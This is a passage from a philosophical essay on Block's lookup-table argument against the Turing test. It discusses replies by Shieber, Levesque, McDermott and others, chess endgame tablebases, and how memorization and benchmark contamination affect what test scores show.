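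Shieber proposes a more exact amendment. He points out that the storage in Block's machine grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but the search does not. His version therefore excludes any system whose storage grows this way. He denies that this is ad hoc, because it amounts to excluding memorization, which is why the machine seemed unintelligent. He also states the condition as a requirement that the system be able to pass tests at least as long as the logarithm of its storage capacity.

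This second form lets us check Block's worry about people. Aaronson estimates that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If each one held a single bit, a brain that worked as a complete table could only handle conversations shorter than three seconds. Allowing a thousand bits per synapse would add only 0.6 seconds. People can talk for hours, so they easily meet Shieber's condition. Some of their mental processes may still take exponentially more time as problems get longer, but his condition concerns only storage.

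Shieber's version still concedes psychologism, because a limit on storage is a condition on the inside of the system. If the table could exist, it would fail that condition while behaving exactly like a system that met it. But Shieber rejects Block's claim that behavior can't show whether the condition holds. If a system passes tests too long for any store that could physically exist, and if its answers are a fair sample of what it could say, the judge can learn without looking inside that it isn't a complete table.

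However, the judge learns only that the system isn't a table, not what it does instead. Aunt Bertha and the computer that calculates her particles would both pass. Shieber acknowledges that some other objection to the Turing test might still succeed. Someone who follows Copeland and Proudfoot doesn't need to include storage in the definition. They can treat the size limit as a fact about which machines could exist, and so concede nothing to Block about what intelligence is.

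### When looking things up is part of adding

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) uses a simpler version of the Chinese room to offer a way to judge systems that look up some answers and work out others. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book, receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to pass back the total.

The room might contain any of four books:

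- Book A lists every answer. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses each number in turn to find the right chapter, section and subsection.
- Book B has a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying, much like the method taught in school.
- Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person adds the numbers on the list one at a time, using the device for each step.
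- Book D works like Book B but handles two digits at a time, using a 100 × 100 table.

Levesque agrees that a person using Book A isn't adding. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, even though each list of numbers fits on one page and its sum has at most twelve digits. A book with only 10²⁰ of those entries would almost never contain a list chosen at random. A short book would be enough, though, if the people outside kept sending in the same few lists.

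Book B is the size of a pamphlet, and Levesque says that someone who learned it would know how to add. He says the same of Books C and D, which amount to adding in base ten billion and base 100. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person with the device would find each answer in one step, and Levesque says that this person would not know how to add. The same table of 10²⁰ sums can therefore be part of adding in one task but replace it in another.

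Levesque cares about how easily the method extends. With small changes, Books B, C and D would work for longer lists and longer numbers, but Book A would not. He says that people who ask whether someone can add usually want to know about a general competence, not the ability to handle lists of exactly twenty numbers. His criterion gives a clearer answer about mixed systems than Block's "richness" does, since a method can rely heavily on lookup and still count as adding. But it also changes why the route matters. Block objects to how little the table does to produce an answer, while Levesque objects that its method can't be extended to new problems.

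Levesque argues that if nobody can fake sums this simple, nobody could fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese either. The comparison is suggestive, but although every workable method of adding these lists is a kind of addition, it is less obvious that every workable method of conversing involves understanding.

### Compression as a measure of intelligence

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed adding a requirement to the test. As McDermott describes it, the program must be of a reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world instead of listing it. They called the extension "non-behavioural" in the title of the 1998 version, so they were open about adding a condition on what is inside the machine.

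Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further and turns compactness into a measure. The intelligence density of a system S is

*I*(S) = log₂ *N*(S) / *C*(S)

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can give to different inputs, and *C* is the length in bits of the program and data that specify it. "Independent" means that knowing one output is almost no help in predicting another. A system memorizes if *C* grows with the number of outputs. It "knows" a domain if *C* stays fixed while *N* grows without limit.

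The multiplication tables from the opening example show how the measure works, if each entry counts as one output. The small table has 144 entries of 8 bits each, or 1,152 bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 144, about 7.2, by 1,152 gives a density of about 0.006. The large table has 9,801 entries of 14 bits each, or 137,214 bits. The logarithm of 9,801 is about 13.3, so the density is about 0.0001. Density falls as a table grows because the number of bits increases much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries.

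Choi allows 800 bits for the school method of multiplication, with 700 for a table of single-digit products and 100 for the rules. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6*n*/800. That is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and more than 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as *n* grows. By contrast, a table of all 100-word conversations in a 10,000-word vocabulary has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

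The measure handles mixed systems well, since the school method scores highly even though most of its 800 bits are a table. But it doesn't settle whether a table can have a competence. Choi's criterion for knowing requires a domain that grows without limit. Someone who thinks the large table can multiply numbers up to 99 is making a claim about a fixed domain, and has been given no reason to accept a criterion that excludes fixed domains.

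The criterion also gives a strange result for the adder circuits inside computers. The number of parts in an adder grows in proportion to the length of the numbers it adds, so its density stays about the same instead of rising. Choi concludes that these circuits compute sums but don't know addition. Yet an adder works out each sum from the digits, much as a person with Book B does. The criterion therefore doesn't separate systems that work out their answers from systems that look them up.

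A further difficulty is how to measure *C*. Choi counts every entry a table stores. But the calculator produced the whole large table, so a short description would also specify it exactly: run the calculator on every pair up to 99 × 99 and store the results. If *C* were the length of the shortest description, the table's *C* would be only slightly larger than the calculator's, and the two would have similar densities. The same is true of a conversation table that programmers worked out from a theory of Aunt Bertha. Counting the stored entries is reasonable, because the machine does contain them. But the table then gets a low score because it stores its answers, and Block and his critics disagree about whether that makes it unintelligent.

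## Replies that a complete table would be competent

Some philosophers grant that the table machine could exist but reject the premise that it would not be intelligent. Block supports that premise mainly by expecting readers to agree with it, so his critics need to show why readers could be wrong to agree.

### The behaviorist reply

A behaviorist would say that a system is competent in a domain if it would correctly answer any question a tester might pick from that domain. Teachers look at children's answers, not inside their heads, to decide whether they can multiply. A critic who says that the large table gives the right product for every pair up to 99 × 99 but still can't multiply those numbers ought to be able to name something it fails to do, and it has no such failure within that range.

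This reply goes back to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in a passage Block quotes, Ryle wrote that people judging whether a performance is intelligent are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not about causes. Ryle held that a glass's brittleness is only the fact that it breaks easily, not a hidden state that makes it break. Similarly, being able to multiply would be the fact that someone gets products right, not a mechanism behind the answers. Dummett's claim about the robot that speaks a language applies the same idea to machines. As Block reads him, Dummett thinks internal processing matters only so far as it affects what the system does or would do.

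Shieber helps to explain the disagreement by comparing a cold, which Peter can fake, with fluent Italian, which Pietro can't. People who reject the Turing test think intelligent talk is like a cough, a symptom that needs a "germ" behind it to be real, though they disagree about what the germ is. For Block it is richness of processing, and for Searle it is intentionality, the property of being about something. People who accept the test think intelligence consists entirely of the symptoms. Shieber imagines a room that returns witty, fluent Italian for an hour, after which a friend says the room is only faking intelligence. Many people would find this as silly as saying that Pietro is only faking his fluent Italian.

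But Pietro's case seems clear partly because no person could have memorized a reply to everything. The comparison shows how people use the word "fluent" when they can safely ignore lookup tables. Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle, and that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

### McDermott's ground rules

McDermott gives the most detailed defense of the table. He argues that nobody can rule out the possibility that it is intelligent, and he begins by setting three ground rules for the thought experiment.

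1. The table must be exhaustive. Shortcuts such as a slot for the judge's name would turn it into an ordinary AI program, which might not be trivial.
2. Thinking beings must not have built the table by acting out all the conversations.
3. It must remain possible that a computer program could model a person's beliefs, desires and reasoning, leaving aside conscious experience.

McDermott defends the second rule with a series of cases. An actor who played Aunt Bertha live could not count as a machine passing the test. In the next case, 10³⁶⁷ actors each record a reply to one possible opening message before the judge types it. The judge hears from only one of them, after a short delay, but is still communicating with a person. The actors then work two messages ahead of the judge, then three, until they have recorded the entire tree before the test begins. McDermott finds no point in the series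 at which the judge stops communicating with the actors, so he excludes the finished recording too.

Such a point arguably exists at the end of the series. Until then, the judge's messages determine which branches the actors work on next. Once the actors have recorded the whole tree, they receive no messages, which is how Block distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio. Block still agrees that the intelligence in such a recording belongs to the people who made it. The rule's main effect is to shift the discussion to tables with some other origin.

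Block can easily accept the third rule, because he allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own. McDermott adds that if no program could model a mind, every program that passed the test would be unintelligent, so nobody would need the table to show that a program can pass without intelligence.

### Turning a program into a table

The third rule implies that a program, M, could model Aunt Bertha and be as intelligent as she is. On each pass through its loop, M reads a message, works out a reply from its knowledge base (a store of what Bertha believes, including what the judge has told her), prints the reply and updates the knowledge base.

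McDermott turns M into a table using methods borrowed from compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run and often rewrite it to make it faster. One method, loop unrolling, replaces repeated passes through a loop with separate copies of its instructions. Programmers call such changes "meaning-preserving" because the program still gives the same output for every input.

A tiny program shows how this works. It reads two numbers, each of which is 1 or 2, and prints a running total after each:

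```
total = 0
repeat twice:
    read n
    total = total + n
    print total
```

The compiler unrolls the loop and writes a separate branch for each number the user might type:

```
read a
if a = 1:  total = 0 + 1;  print total;  read b
           if b = 1:  total = 1 + 1;  print total
           if b = 2:  total = 1 + 2;  print total
if a = 2:  total = 0 + 2;  print total;  read b
           if b = 1:  total = 2 + 1;  print total
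           if b = 2:  total = 2 + 2;  print total
```

Every sum now contains only known numbers, so the compiler can do the sums in advance and keep the results:

```
read a
if a = 1:  print 1;  read b
           if b = 1:  print 2
           if b = 2:  print 3
if a = 2:  print 2;  read b
           if b = 1:  print 3
           if b = 2:  print 4
```

The last version prints the same numbers as the first, but it contains no addition and no longer keeps a total.

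The conversion of M follows the same pattern:

1. The compiler gives the loop a time budget of one hour. Each turn uses up the time needed to type the message and the reply, so the loop has to end.
2. It writes a branch for each of the roughly 10³⁶⁷ messages the judge might type.
3. Within each branch it knows both the message and the knowledge base, so it works out the reply, its timing and the updated knowledge base in advance. If M uses random numbers, the compiler draws them now.
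4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 inside every branch until the time budget runs out.
5. It flattens the branches into one long list of instructions, each of the form "if the first message was X and the second was Y, print Z".

The result is equivalent to Block's table. M's knowledge base might have contained a record that Bertha's husband is called Herb. The finished list has no such record, but it has the reply "Herb" in every branch where the judge asks for his name.

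McDermott then asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent. Its replies never changed, and he finds no plausible step at which it could have lost its mental states. He concludes that the table is an optimized form of M, suited to a world where storage is unlimited and M only has to run for an hour, and that the table has mental states if M does.

He makes a separate argument about the tree version. A computer running for a limited time can pass through only finitely many states, and a complex program will almost never return to the same one. A diagram of everything M could do in an hour would therefore be a tree like Block's. The diagram doesn't show whether the machine gets from one node to the next by lookup or by reasoning, so it alone can't show that the machine is trivial.

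### Whether the conversion preserves a mind

The small program still has to do every sum when it runs, even after its loop is unrolled and its branches are written out. The adding disappears when the compiler replaces 1 + 2 with 3. In M's case, the working-out of replies disappears from the conversation at step 3.

The conversion happens one turn of the conversation at a time. Partway through, the program looks up its first ten replies and works out the rest. A critic can say that this program starts thinking at the eleventh message, and that each further round of conversion shortens the part of the hour in which it thinks, until there is none left. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the two ends alike. Philosophers call the mistake of inferring that it does a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but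 taking away enough grains does.

One can also run the series backwards, starting from the judgment that the table isn't intelligent. Someone who is sure of that and finds no step at which intelligence enters would conclude that M isn't intelligent either. The steps alone don't show whether to trust the starting judgment about M or the one about the table.

McDermott expects the objection that the conversion gradually replaces thinking with mere dispositions to reply. He answers that behaviorism failed because nobody could list all the dispositions that a belief amounts to, whereas for an hour's conversation the list is finite and could in principle be written out. But this shows only that somebody could describe everything a believer would type, not that believing something is no more than being disposed to type those things, which Block denies.

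The phrase "meaning-preserving" doesn't help either, because it means only that the outputs stay the same. McDermott says his third rule amounts to accepting that functionalism about beliefs and desires might be true. On that view, a state is a belief because of its causal role, including its effects on other internal states. The conversion removes the knowledge base and with it the states that played those roles. A functionalist could therefore consistently hold that M has beliefs and the table has none.

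It is also doubtful that the converted table satisfies the second ground rule. McDermott calls the conversion "perfectly mindless", so on his account no thinking beings take part in building the table. But to store M's reply to a message, the compiler has to work out what M would say, which in effect means running M. If M thinks when it runs, the compiler has produced that thinking in every possible conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), a blog post about consciousness and giant lookup tables. He says that calculating a complete table from a specification of a human brain would create "uncounted googols of human beings" (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰).

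### Tables with no author

McDermott allows that a table could also come into existence by chance, although nearly all random tables would print gibberish. A few would prove theorems or compose symphonies in the style of Mozart. He denies that most random tables would have mental states. But if one of them could pass the Turing test, he says, nobody could dismiss the possibility that it is an optimized version of some model of a mind.

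Including a table that arose by accident goes further than the conversion argument, which says that a converted table keeps what M had. The accidental table was never M, so McDermott has to assume that having the same entries as a converted table is enough, whatever the history. Block also thinks history makes no difference, but he concludes that both tables are unintelligent.

Yudkowsky would first ask where the table came from, because a table whose replies sound human is far too improbable to go unexplained. He compares a table calculated from a brain to a cellphone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end. If the table was picked from randomly generated ones because it sounded human, he thinks whatever picked it was probably conscious. He thinks a humanlike table that arose by pure chance would not be conscious, but he offers this only as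 his opinion.

Yudkowsky's question is about consciousness, but it also applies to competence. People can rely on the products in the large multiplication table because a calculator computed them. A behaviorist and Block could both accept this explanation and still disagree about whether the table itself can multiply.

### Earlier and later states

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, agree with Block that Blockhead is unintelligent and try to explain why. They say that someone who always does what an expert advises, or who follows a huge tree of moves prepared by grandmasters, may play good chess without being good at chess. They also say that a person who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. They see the judgment about Blockhead as a natural extension of such cases.

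In the familiar cases, a tester could discover the lack of understanding by asking more questions, but no question would reveal it in Blockhead. The person with the table of square roots would soon struggle to answer if someone asked why 12 is the square root of 144, or what square roots are for. Blockhead's complete conversation table has a sensible reply to both questions.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's main argument is about causes. A person's later thoughts depend on their earlier ones in rich and complex ways. In Blockhead, everything is written down in advance. Each node of its tree lists possible inputs and a stored output for each, and only the active node changes during a conversation. Earlier events select the node but don't affect its contents. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe determines when the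 cook turns to the sauce recipe, but not what is in the sauce recipe.

Suppose a user types 1 into the original running-total program, and a fault then changes the stored total from 1 to 5. If the user types 2 next, the program prints 7. If a fault makes the final version print 5 after the first number, it still prints 3 when the user types 2, because that answer was stored from the start. The two versions give the same output for every input when both work properly, but their earlier states affect their later ones differently.

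McDermott replies that the difference is one of detail, not of kind. M's code is also fixed before the conversation starts, and each message only moves M from one possible state to another. This is true of a diagram that shows only M's states and the moves between them. The faulty total shows that two machines with the same diagram can work differently inside, but it doesn't show that thinking requires one kind of mechanism. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson take that requirement from the ordinary idea of belief, so a behaviorist who doubts that it is part of that idea can resist their conclusion.

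McDermott thinks the square-root example makes a different mistake by treating one part of a computer as if it were a person. Readers picture a clerk consulting a table, notice that the clerk doesn't understand, and conclude that the machine doesn't either. But most computers look up instructions in a table at some level, and nobody thinks that settles what the whole system understands. If the table is M in another form, he argues, it could remember that the judge had set it three arithmetic problems. It couldn't remember looking up its answers, because no state of M corresponds to that memory. People likewise don't remember signals passing between parts of their brains. This is a good answer to the clerk example, but the argument about causes doesn't depend on that example.

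### Blaming the behavior instead

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviorism. Ben-Yami appeals to Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

If this is right, one can accept premise 3 and still reject psychologism, but only if there is a fault in the machine's behavior. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a possible fault in discussing Searle's Chinese room. A system that only exchanges text can respond to the word "book" but never to a book, so they say it doesn't know what the word stands for. The same would be true of a table machine connected to a keyboard, but not of Block's robot, which has a stored response to everything its senses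 could detect and would pick up the right book when asked. Anyone who thinks the robot's behavior shows that it lacks intelligence has to find another fault.

### Chess endgames

Complete tables exist for some tasks. A chess endgame tablebase covers every position with a small number of pieces and records whether the player to move will win, lose or draw if both sides play perfectly. The largest complete set covers positions with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, gives the number of legal positions with exactly seven pieces as 423,836,835,667,331. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position, and took five months to generate.

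Each extra piece multiplies the number of chess positions by roughly a hundred. The forum thread *7-men Syzygy attempt* gives about 26 billion legal positions for five pieces and 3.8 trillion for six. With eight there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶. In *Op1*, in February 2026, Lichess announced tables for the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. These make up only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endgames in real games. The tables take up about 69 terabytes. A contributor to another forum thread, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated in May 2026 that computing the full eight-piece set would take about three years.

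Programmers build these tables backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis:

1. The program marks every checkmate as a loss for the player who has been mated.
2. It marks a position as a win if the player to move has at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
3. It marks a position as a loss if every available move leaves the opponent in a won position.
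4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers complete the smaller tables first.

The tables' moves are better than human play. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, a single bishop move would have saved a draw for one of the players. Lichess says that it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and a lookup in the new tables confirms it. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 1,034 half-moves (counting each player's moves separately) to reach a winning capture.

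The domain is also closed, meaning that no legal move leads out of it. Captured pieces never return to the board, and a promotion only swaps a pawn for another piece, so play from a seven-piece position never reaches one with eight. The new eight-piece tables are also closed when combined with the seven-piece ones, because two opposing pawns can't get past each other without a capture, and any capture leaves seven pieces. An opponent therefore can't produce a position that the tables lack, whereas a questioner can go outside the large multiplication table by asking for 100 × 100.

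A program that plays from a tablebase does a little more than look up a move. The tables store results and distances to some goal, so the program lists the legal moves, looks up the position each one leads to and chooses the best. Whether its choice is right depends on the rules the tables assume. In competitive chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The seven-piece Syzygy tables account for this rule, but the new eight-piece ones don't, so some positions they list as wins may be draws in a real game. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson noted that a change of rules can make a lookup tree useless, and that adding branches for other rules would make the tree even larger.

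### Doing, understanding and being intelligent

The behaviorist reply is convincing on whether a table can do a task. The tablebase leads to a move that secures the best possible result in any position it covers, under the rules it assumes. People use it to find world champions' mistakes, so it would be odd to say that looking up the answers means it can't play these endgames.

The tablebase's perfect play doesn't show that it understands endgames. Someone who understands an endgame can usually explain why a move wins, recognize the same plan in a position with nine pieces and say what would happen under a different rule. The tablebase can do none of this. A behaviorist can accept that it plays perfectly without understanding, because explaining a plan is also behavior. This argument doesn't work for the complete conversation table, which would explain its remarks whenever the judge asked.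 Anyone who denies that it understands its remarks has to appeal either to how it produces the explanations or to something it can't do outside the conversation.

Perfect play in a few endgames, like a pocket calculator's arithmetic, is also little evidence of intelligence in Block's sense. The tablebase therefore shows that a table can be fully capable in a real domain, but it doesn't test his premise about the conversation machine. Block already grants that the machine can converse. If "competent" means only that, the behaviorist reply is compatible with his argument. It contradicts him only if "competent" is also meant to imply "intelligent".

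Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's distinction between playing good chess and being good at chess fits a person who uses a tablebase better than it fits the tablebase program. The person may lose without the tables, so the ability isn't theirs. The program includes its tables, and in every position they cover it would play at least as well as a player who worked out every move.

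## The argument that the route matters only as a predictor

A chess player who only wants the best move in a seven-piece endgame has no reason to care that the tablebase program looks it up. Most tests, however, cover only a sample of the questions that matter. On the predictive view, the only reason to care how a system gets its answers is that this helps predict whether it will answer the untested questions correctly.

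The argument for the view has six steps:

1. A test score comes from a sample of the questions in some domain.
2. The people who use the score want to know about the rest of the domain.
3. Systems with the same score can differ on the rest of the domain because they use different routes.
4. Information about a system's route can therefore improve predictions about the rest of the domain.
5. If someone already knew how the system would answer every question in the domain, information about its route would tell them nothing more about its competence.
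6. Therefore, the route matters only as evidence of how the system would do on questions nobody has asked.

The first four steps are hardly controversial, and Block could accept them all, but he would reject step 5. Step 5 is easy to confuse with a weaker claim that is obviously true, that someone who knew all of a system's answers would learn nothing more about those answers by looking inside. To get from answers to competence, one has to assume, as behaviorists do, that a system has the competence if it would answer every question correctly. The predictive view therefore gives Block no new reason to change his mind.

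A more modest version of the argument avoids this assumption. Someone who only needs correct answers can ignore the question of competence. A shopkeeper wants the till to print correct totals, and cares how it adds only if the method might affect the totals.

### Two systems that score 90%

A simple formula shows how the same score can come from very different systems. Suppose a system has stored the answers to some of the items on a test. Its expected score is

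*s* = π*m* + (1 − π)*g*

where π is the share of the items it has stored, *m* is its success rate on those items and *g* is its success rate on the others.

System A has stored none of the items (π = 0) and gets 90% of them right (*g* = 0.9). System B has stored seven-eighths of the items (π = 0.875), always reproduces those answers correctly (*m* = 1), and gets a fifth of the others right (*g* = 0.2). B's expected score is therefore 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9, the same as A's. On fresh items, which neither can have stored, A scores 90% and B scores 20%.

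Many other combinations also give 90%. In each row below, the system reproduces its stored answers perfectly.

| Share of test items stored (π) | Success rate on other items (*g*) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.875 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 90% |

A tester who knows only the score can't tell which row describes the system. Looking inside the system might help, for example by showing that it has stored most of the test, but the tester can also just ask new questions.

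Suppose the system is either A or B, and it gets nine out of ten fresh items right. A would do this about 39% of the time, and B about four times in a million. The result favors A over B by about 95,000 to 1. A tester who had thought B a thousand times more likely beforehand should now think A about 95 times more likely.

Inspecting the route would add little to this. An inspection that identified the system correctly 99% of the time, whichever system it was, would shift the odds by a factor of 99, about as much as three correct answers to fresh items. If the inspection now indicated system B, the odds would still favor A by nearly 1,000 to 1.

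Ten items are enough to distinguish A from B only because their accuracy on fresh items differs so much. A system that gets 70% of fresh items right would score nine out of ten about 12% of the time, so the same result would favor A over that system by only about 3 to 1. The tester would need more items, or some other evidence, to tell those two apart.

### How much a random sample can show

Shieber uses random sampling to answer the objection that passing a Turing test shows only what a system did on one occasion, not what it has the capacity to do. He compares the test to throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, the red region almost certainly covers more than half the board, though three out of four darts would be much weaker evidence.

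To make this exact, Shieber counts a system as having the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible series of questions. The tester draws *k* series at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than 75% of them. A false positive is a system that passes without having the capacity. Shieber uses the Chernoff bound, a standard result about random samples, to show that the chance of a false positive is less than e^(−*k*/16), a bound that falls exponentially as the test gets longer.

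| Questions (*k*) | Shieber's figure for the chance | Value of e^(−*k*/16) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 518 |
| 300 | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

Shieber's figure for 300 questions is wrong. The formula gives about 7 × 10⁻⁹, and reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 369 questions. He says that at his rate we should expect no false positives even after testing as many systems as there are people. With the corrected figure, the bound allows nearly 60 false positives among eight billion systems. The error doesn't affect his argument, because this form of the bound is very loose. A sharper form puts the chance for 300 questions below 1 in 10¹⁷.

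The 16 in the formula depends on the gap between the two thresholds. If having the capacity meant handling 80% of all possible questions, and the pass mark were 90%, the bound would be e^(−*k*/40), and the tester would need two and a half times as many questions for the same assurance.

### The condition that contamination breaks

The bound holds only if the answers a system has stored are unrelated to which questions the tester draws. So in practice, the tester has to choose the questions at random and keep them secret until the test.

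Shieber models this on the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter says he knows that two large networks of points and lines are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself. She tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, redraws it with the points shuffled and asks Peter which one she chose. If the networks differ, Peter can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. But if Peter has seen the results of the coin tosses, he can answer correctly every time without knowing anything about the networks.

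Contamination gives a model the same advantage, even if a benchmark's makers drew its items at random. If B had stored seven-eighths of a benchmark with 1,000 items, it would score about 90%, although it gets only 20% of fresh items right. The 1 in 10²⁷ chance in the table would be irrelevant, because B wouldn't have got its score by luck.

Memorizing a test also takes relatively little storage. As Shieber points out, the storage needed for a fixed set of conversations grows only in proportion to their length, not exponentially as it does for Blockhead. The physical limits that rule out Blockhead therefore don't rule out a system that has memorized a benchmark.

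Shieber adds that a reader of a test's transcript doesn't know, as the tester does, whether the questions were random and secret. He gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which the presenter asks only questions that the program can handle. The demo may impress the audience, but the presenter learns nothing from it. Shieber concludes that you can be sure only if you ask the questions yourself. He accepts a reviewer's point that readers of scientific papers are in a similar position and reasonably trust the publishing system.

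### When fresh questions are not enough

Testing on fresh items settled the choice between A and B without any inspection. But a tester can't always draw fresh items from the whole domain of interest, which may include rare or dangerous situations, or ones that haven't arisen yet. The route is more useful as evidence in these cases.

Yetman explains why some routes carry over to new conditions better than others by contrasting table lookup with processing that uses representations. Representations are internal states that stand in for features of the world, as a map of Toronto stands in for its streets. According to Yetman, a central function of representations is to enable robust behavior, which small changes in conditions don't disrupt. For example, someone with a map can find another way when a street is closed, which someone who has only memorized a single list of turns can't do.

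A map doesn't guarantee success, though, since Yetman notes that a person who always lines up its compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Finding a representation inside a system is therefore a reason to expect consistent behavior, but a tester still has to check whether that behavior is right. Yetman also treats the route as more than evidence about performance, since systems that use representations are, on this account, more plausible candidates for having cognition at all.

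The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a purely predictive reason for looking inside a model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that OpenAI's model builds symbolic models of unfamiliar puzzles, but says the key question is how robust this ability is. Without a clearer sense of what is "under the hood", he is less confident about what the model can and can't do.

A score can also be a poor guide for reasons unrelated to stored answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This isn't evidence of memorization, because benchmark questions and office work may be different domains, in which case even a fair sample of one would be a poor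 guide to the other.

### Storing everything and still generalizing

A system can both store answers and generalize, though Systems A and B may suggest otherwise. One simple method that does both is nearest-neighbor prediction. It stores every example it is given, together with the answer. For a new question, it finds the most similar stored example and gives that example's answer.

Suppose such a system holds the 81 products of multiples of ten from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90, and someone asks for 47 × 62. It has no entry for this pair, so it uses the nearest one, 50 × 60, and prints 3,000. The correct product is 2,914, so the answer is within 3%. People make the same estimate when they round both numbers before multiplying.

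How well this system generalizes depends on how accurate its answers must be. It will get almost every fresh item wrong if the test requires exact products, but if a rough estimate is enough, it will do well on most large numbers and worse on small ones, such as 13 × 13, for which it prints 100 instead of 169. The stored entries and the rule for using them are the same in both tests, but *g* is close to zero in the first and may be high in the second.

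Nearest-neighbor prediction works when similar questions have similar answers and the system has stored enough examples. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the method's error rate in sorting items into categories becomes at most twice the lowest rate that any method could achieve.

A nearest-neighbor system could therefore have stored seven-eighths of a test, as B has, and still get 90% of fresh items right. It would score almost 99% on the test. Finding stored answers inside a system tells a tester something about π but not necessarily about *g*. To predict *g*, the tester needs to know what the system does when it finds no exact match. The small multiplication table prints nothing, while the nearest-neighbor system prints the best match it has. Knowing the method also helps to predict where errors will occur, since they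 are more likely on questions far from any stored example.

### Blockhead on the predictive view

In the formula, Blockhead has π = 1 and *m* = 1 for the hour its table covers, and the value of *g* makes no difference because no items fall outside the table. Someone who holds the predictive view will find no fault with the machine during that hour.

When the hour is up, the machine has no more entries and fails completely. A judge who had read only its earlier conversations would have no warning, because its last replies are as sensible as its first. Someone who knew about the table could predict to the minute when the machine would stop making sense. In a closed domain such as a chess endgame, the table covers every position that can arise, so knowing about it doesn't even help predict a failure.

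The predictive view also suggests an explanation for why most readers think Blockhead has no intelligence. Any conversation table that people could actually meet is incomplete, so anyone who learns that a speaker is reciting stored lines is right to expect a failure soon. Readers may be carrying this expectation over to Blockhead, whose table is complete. Block can reply that he tells his readers the table is complete, and most of them still think it has no intelligence. The explanation shows only how their reaction could be a mistake.

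### Measuring how quickly a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made a related proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. By his measure, if two systems started with the same knowledge and reached the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million, the first would count as more intelligent.

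Chollet agrees with the predictive view that performance on familiar tasks is a poor guide to performance on new ones. But he also counts efficient learning as part of intelligence itself, not just a sign of how a system will do later. Blockhead would presumably score very low, since its programmers supplied all its replies in advance and it never acquires a skill. That score depends on what the machine started with and what it learned, whereas Block's verdict depends on how it processes each message.

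Chollet's paper included a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests, which it says measure "skill acquisition efficiency".

AI systems have largely caught up with them. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the grid format but is harder to solve by brute force. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 24% as the best score in the 2025 competition. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning system a year later, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private test, and four teams passed 85%.

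The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The organizers keep some of the games hidden, as Shieber's argument requires, and ARC Prize says the games therefore "can't be memorized".

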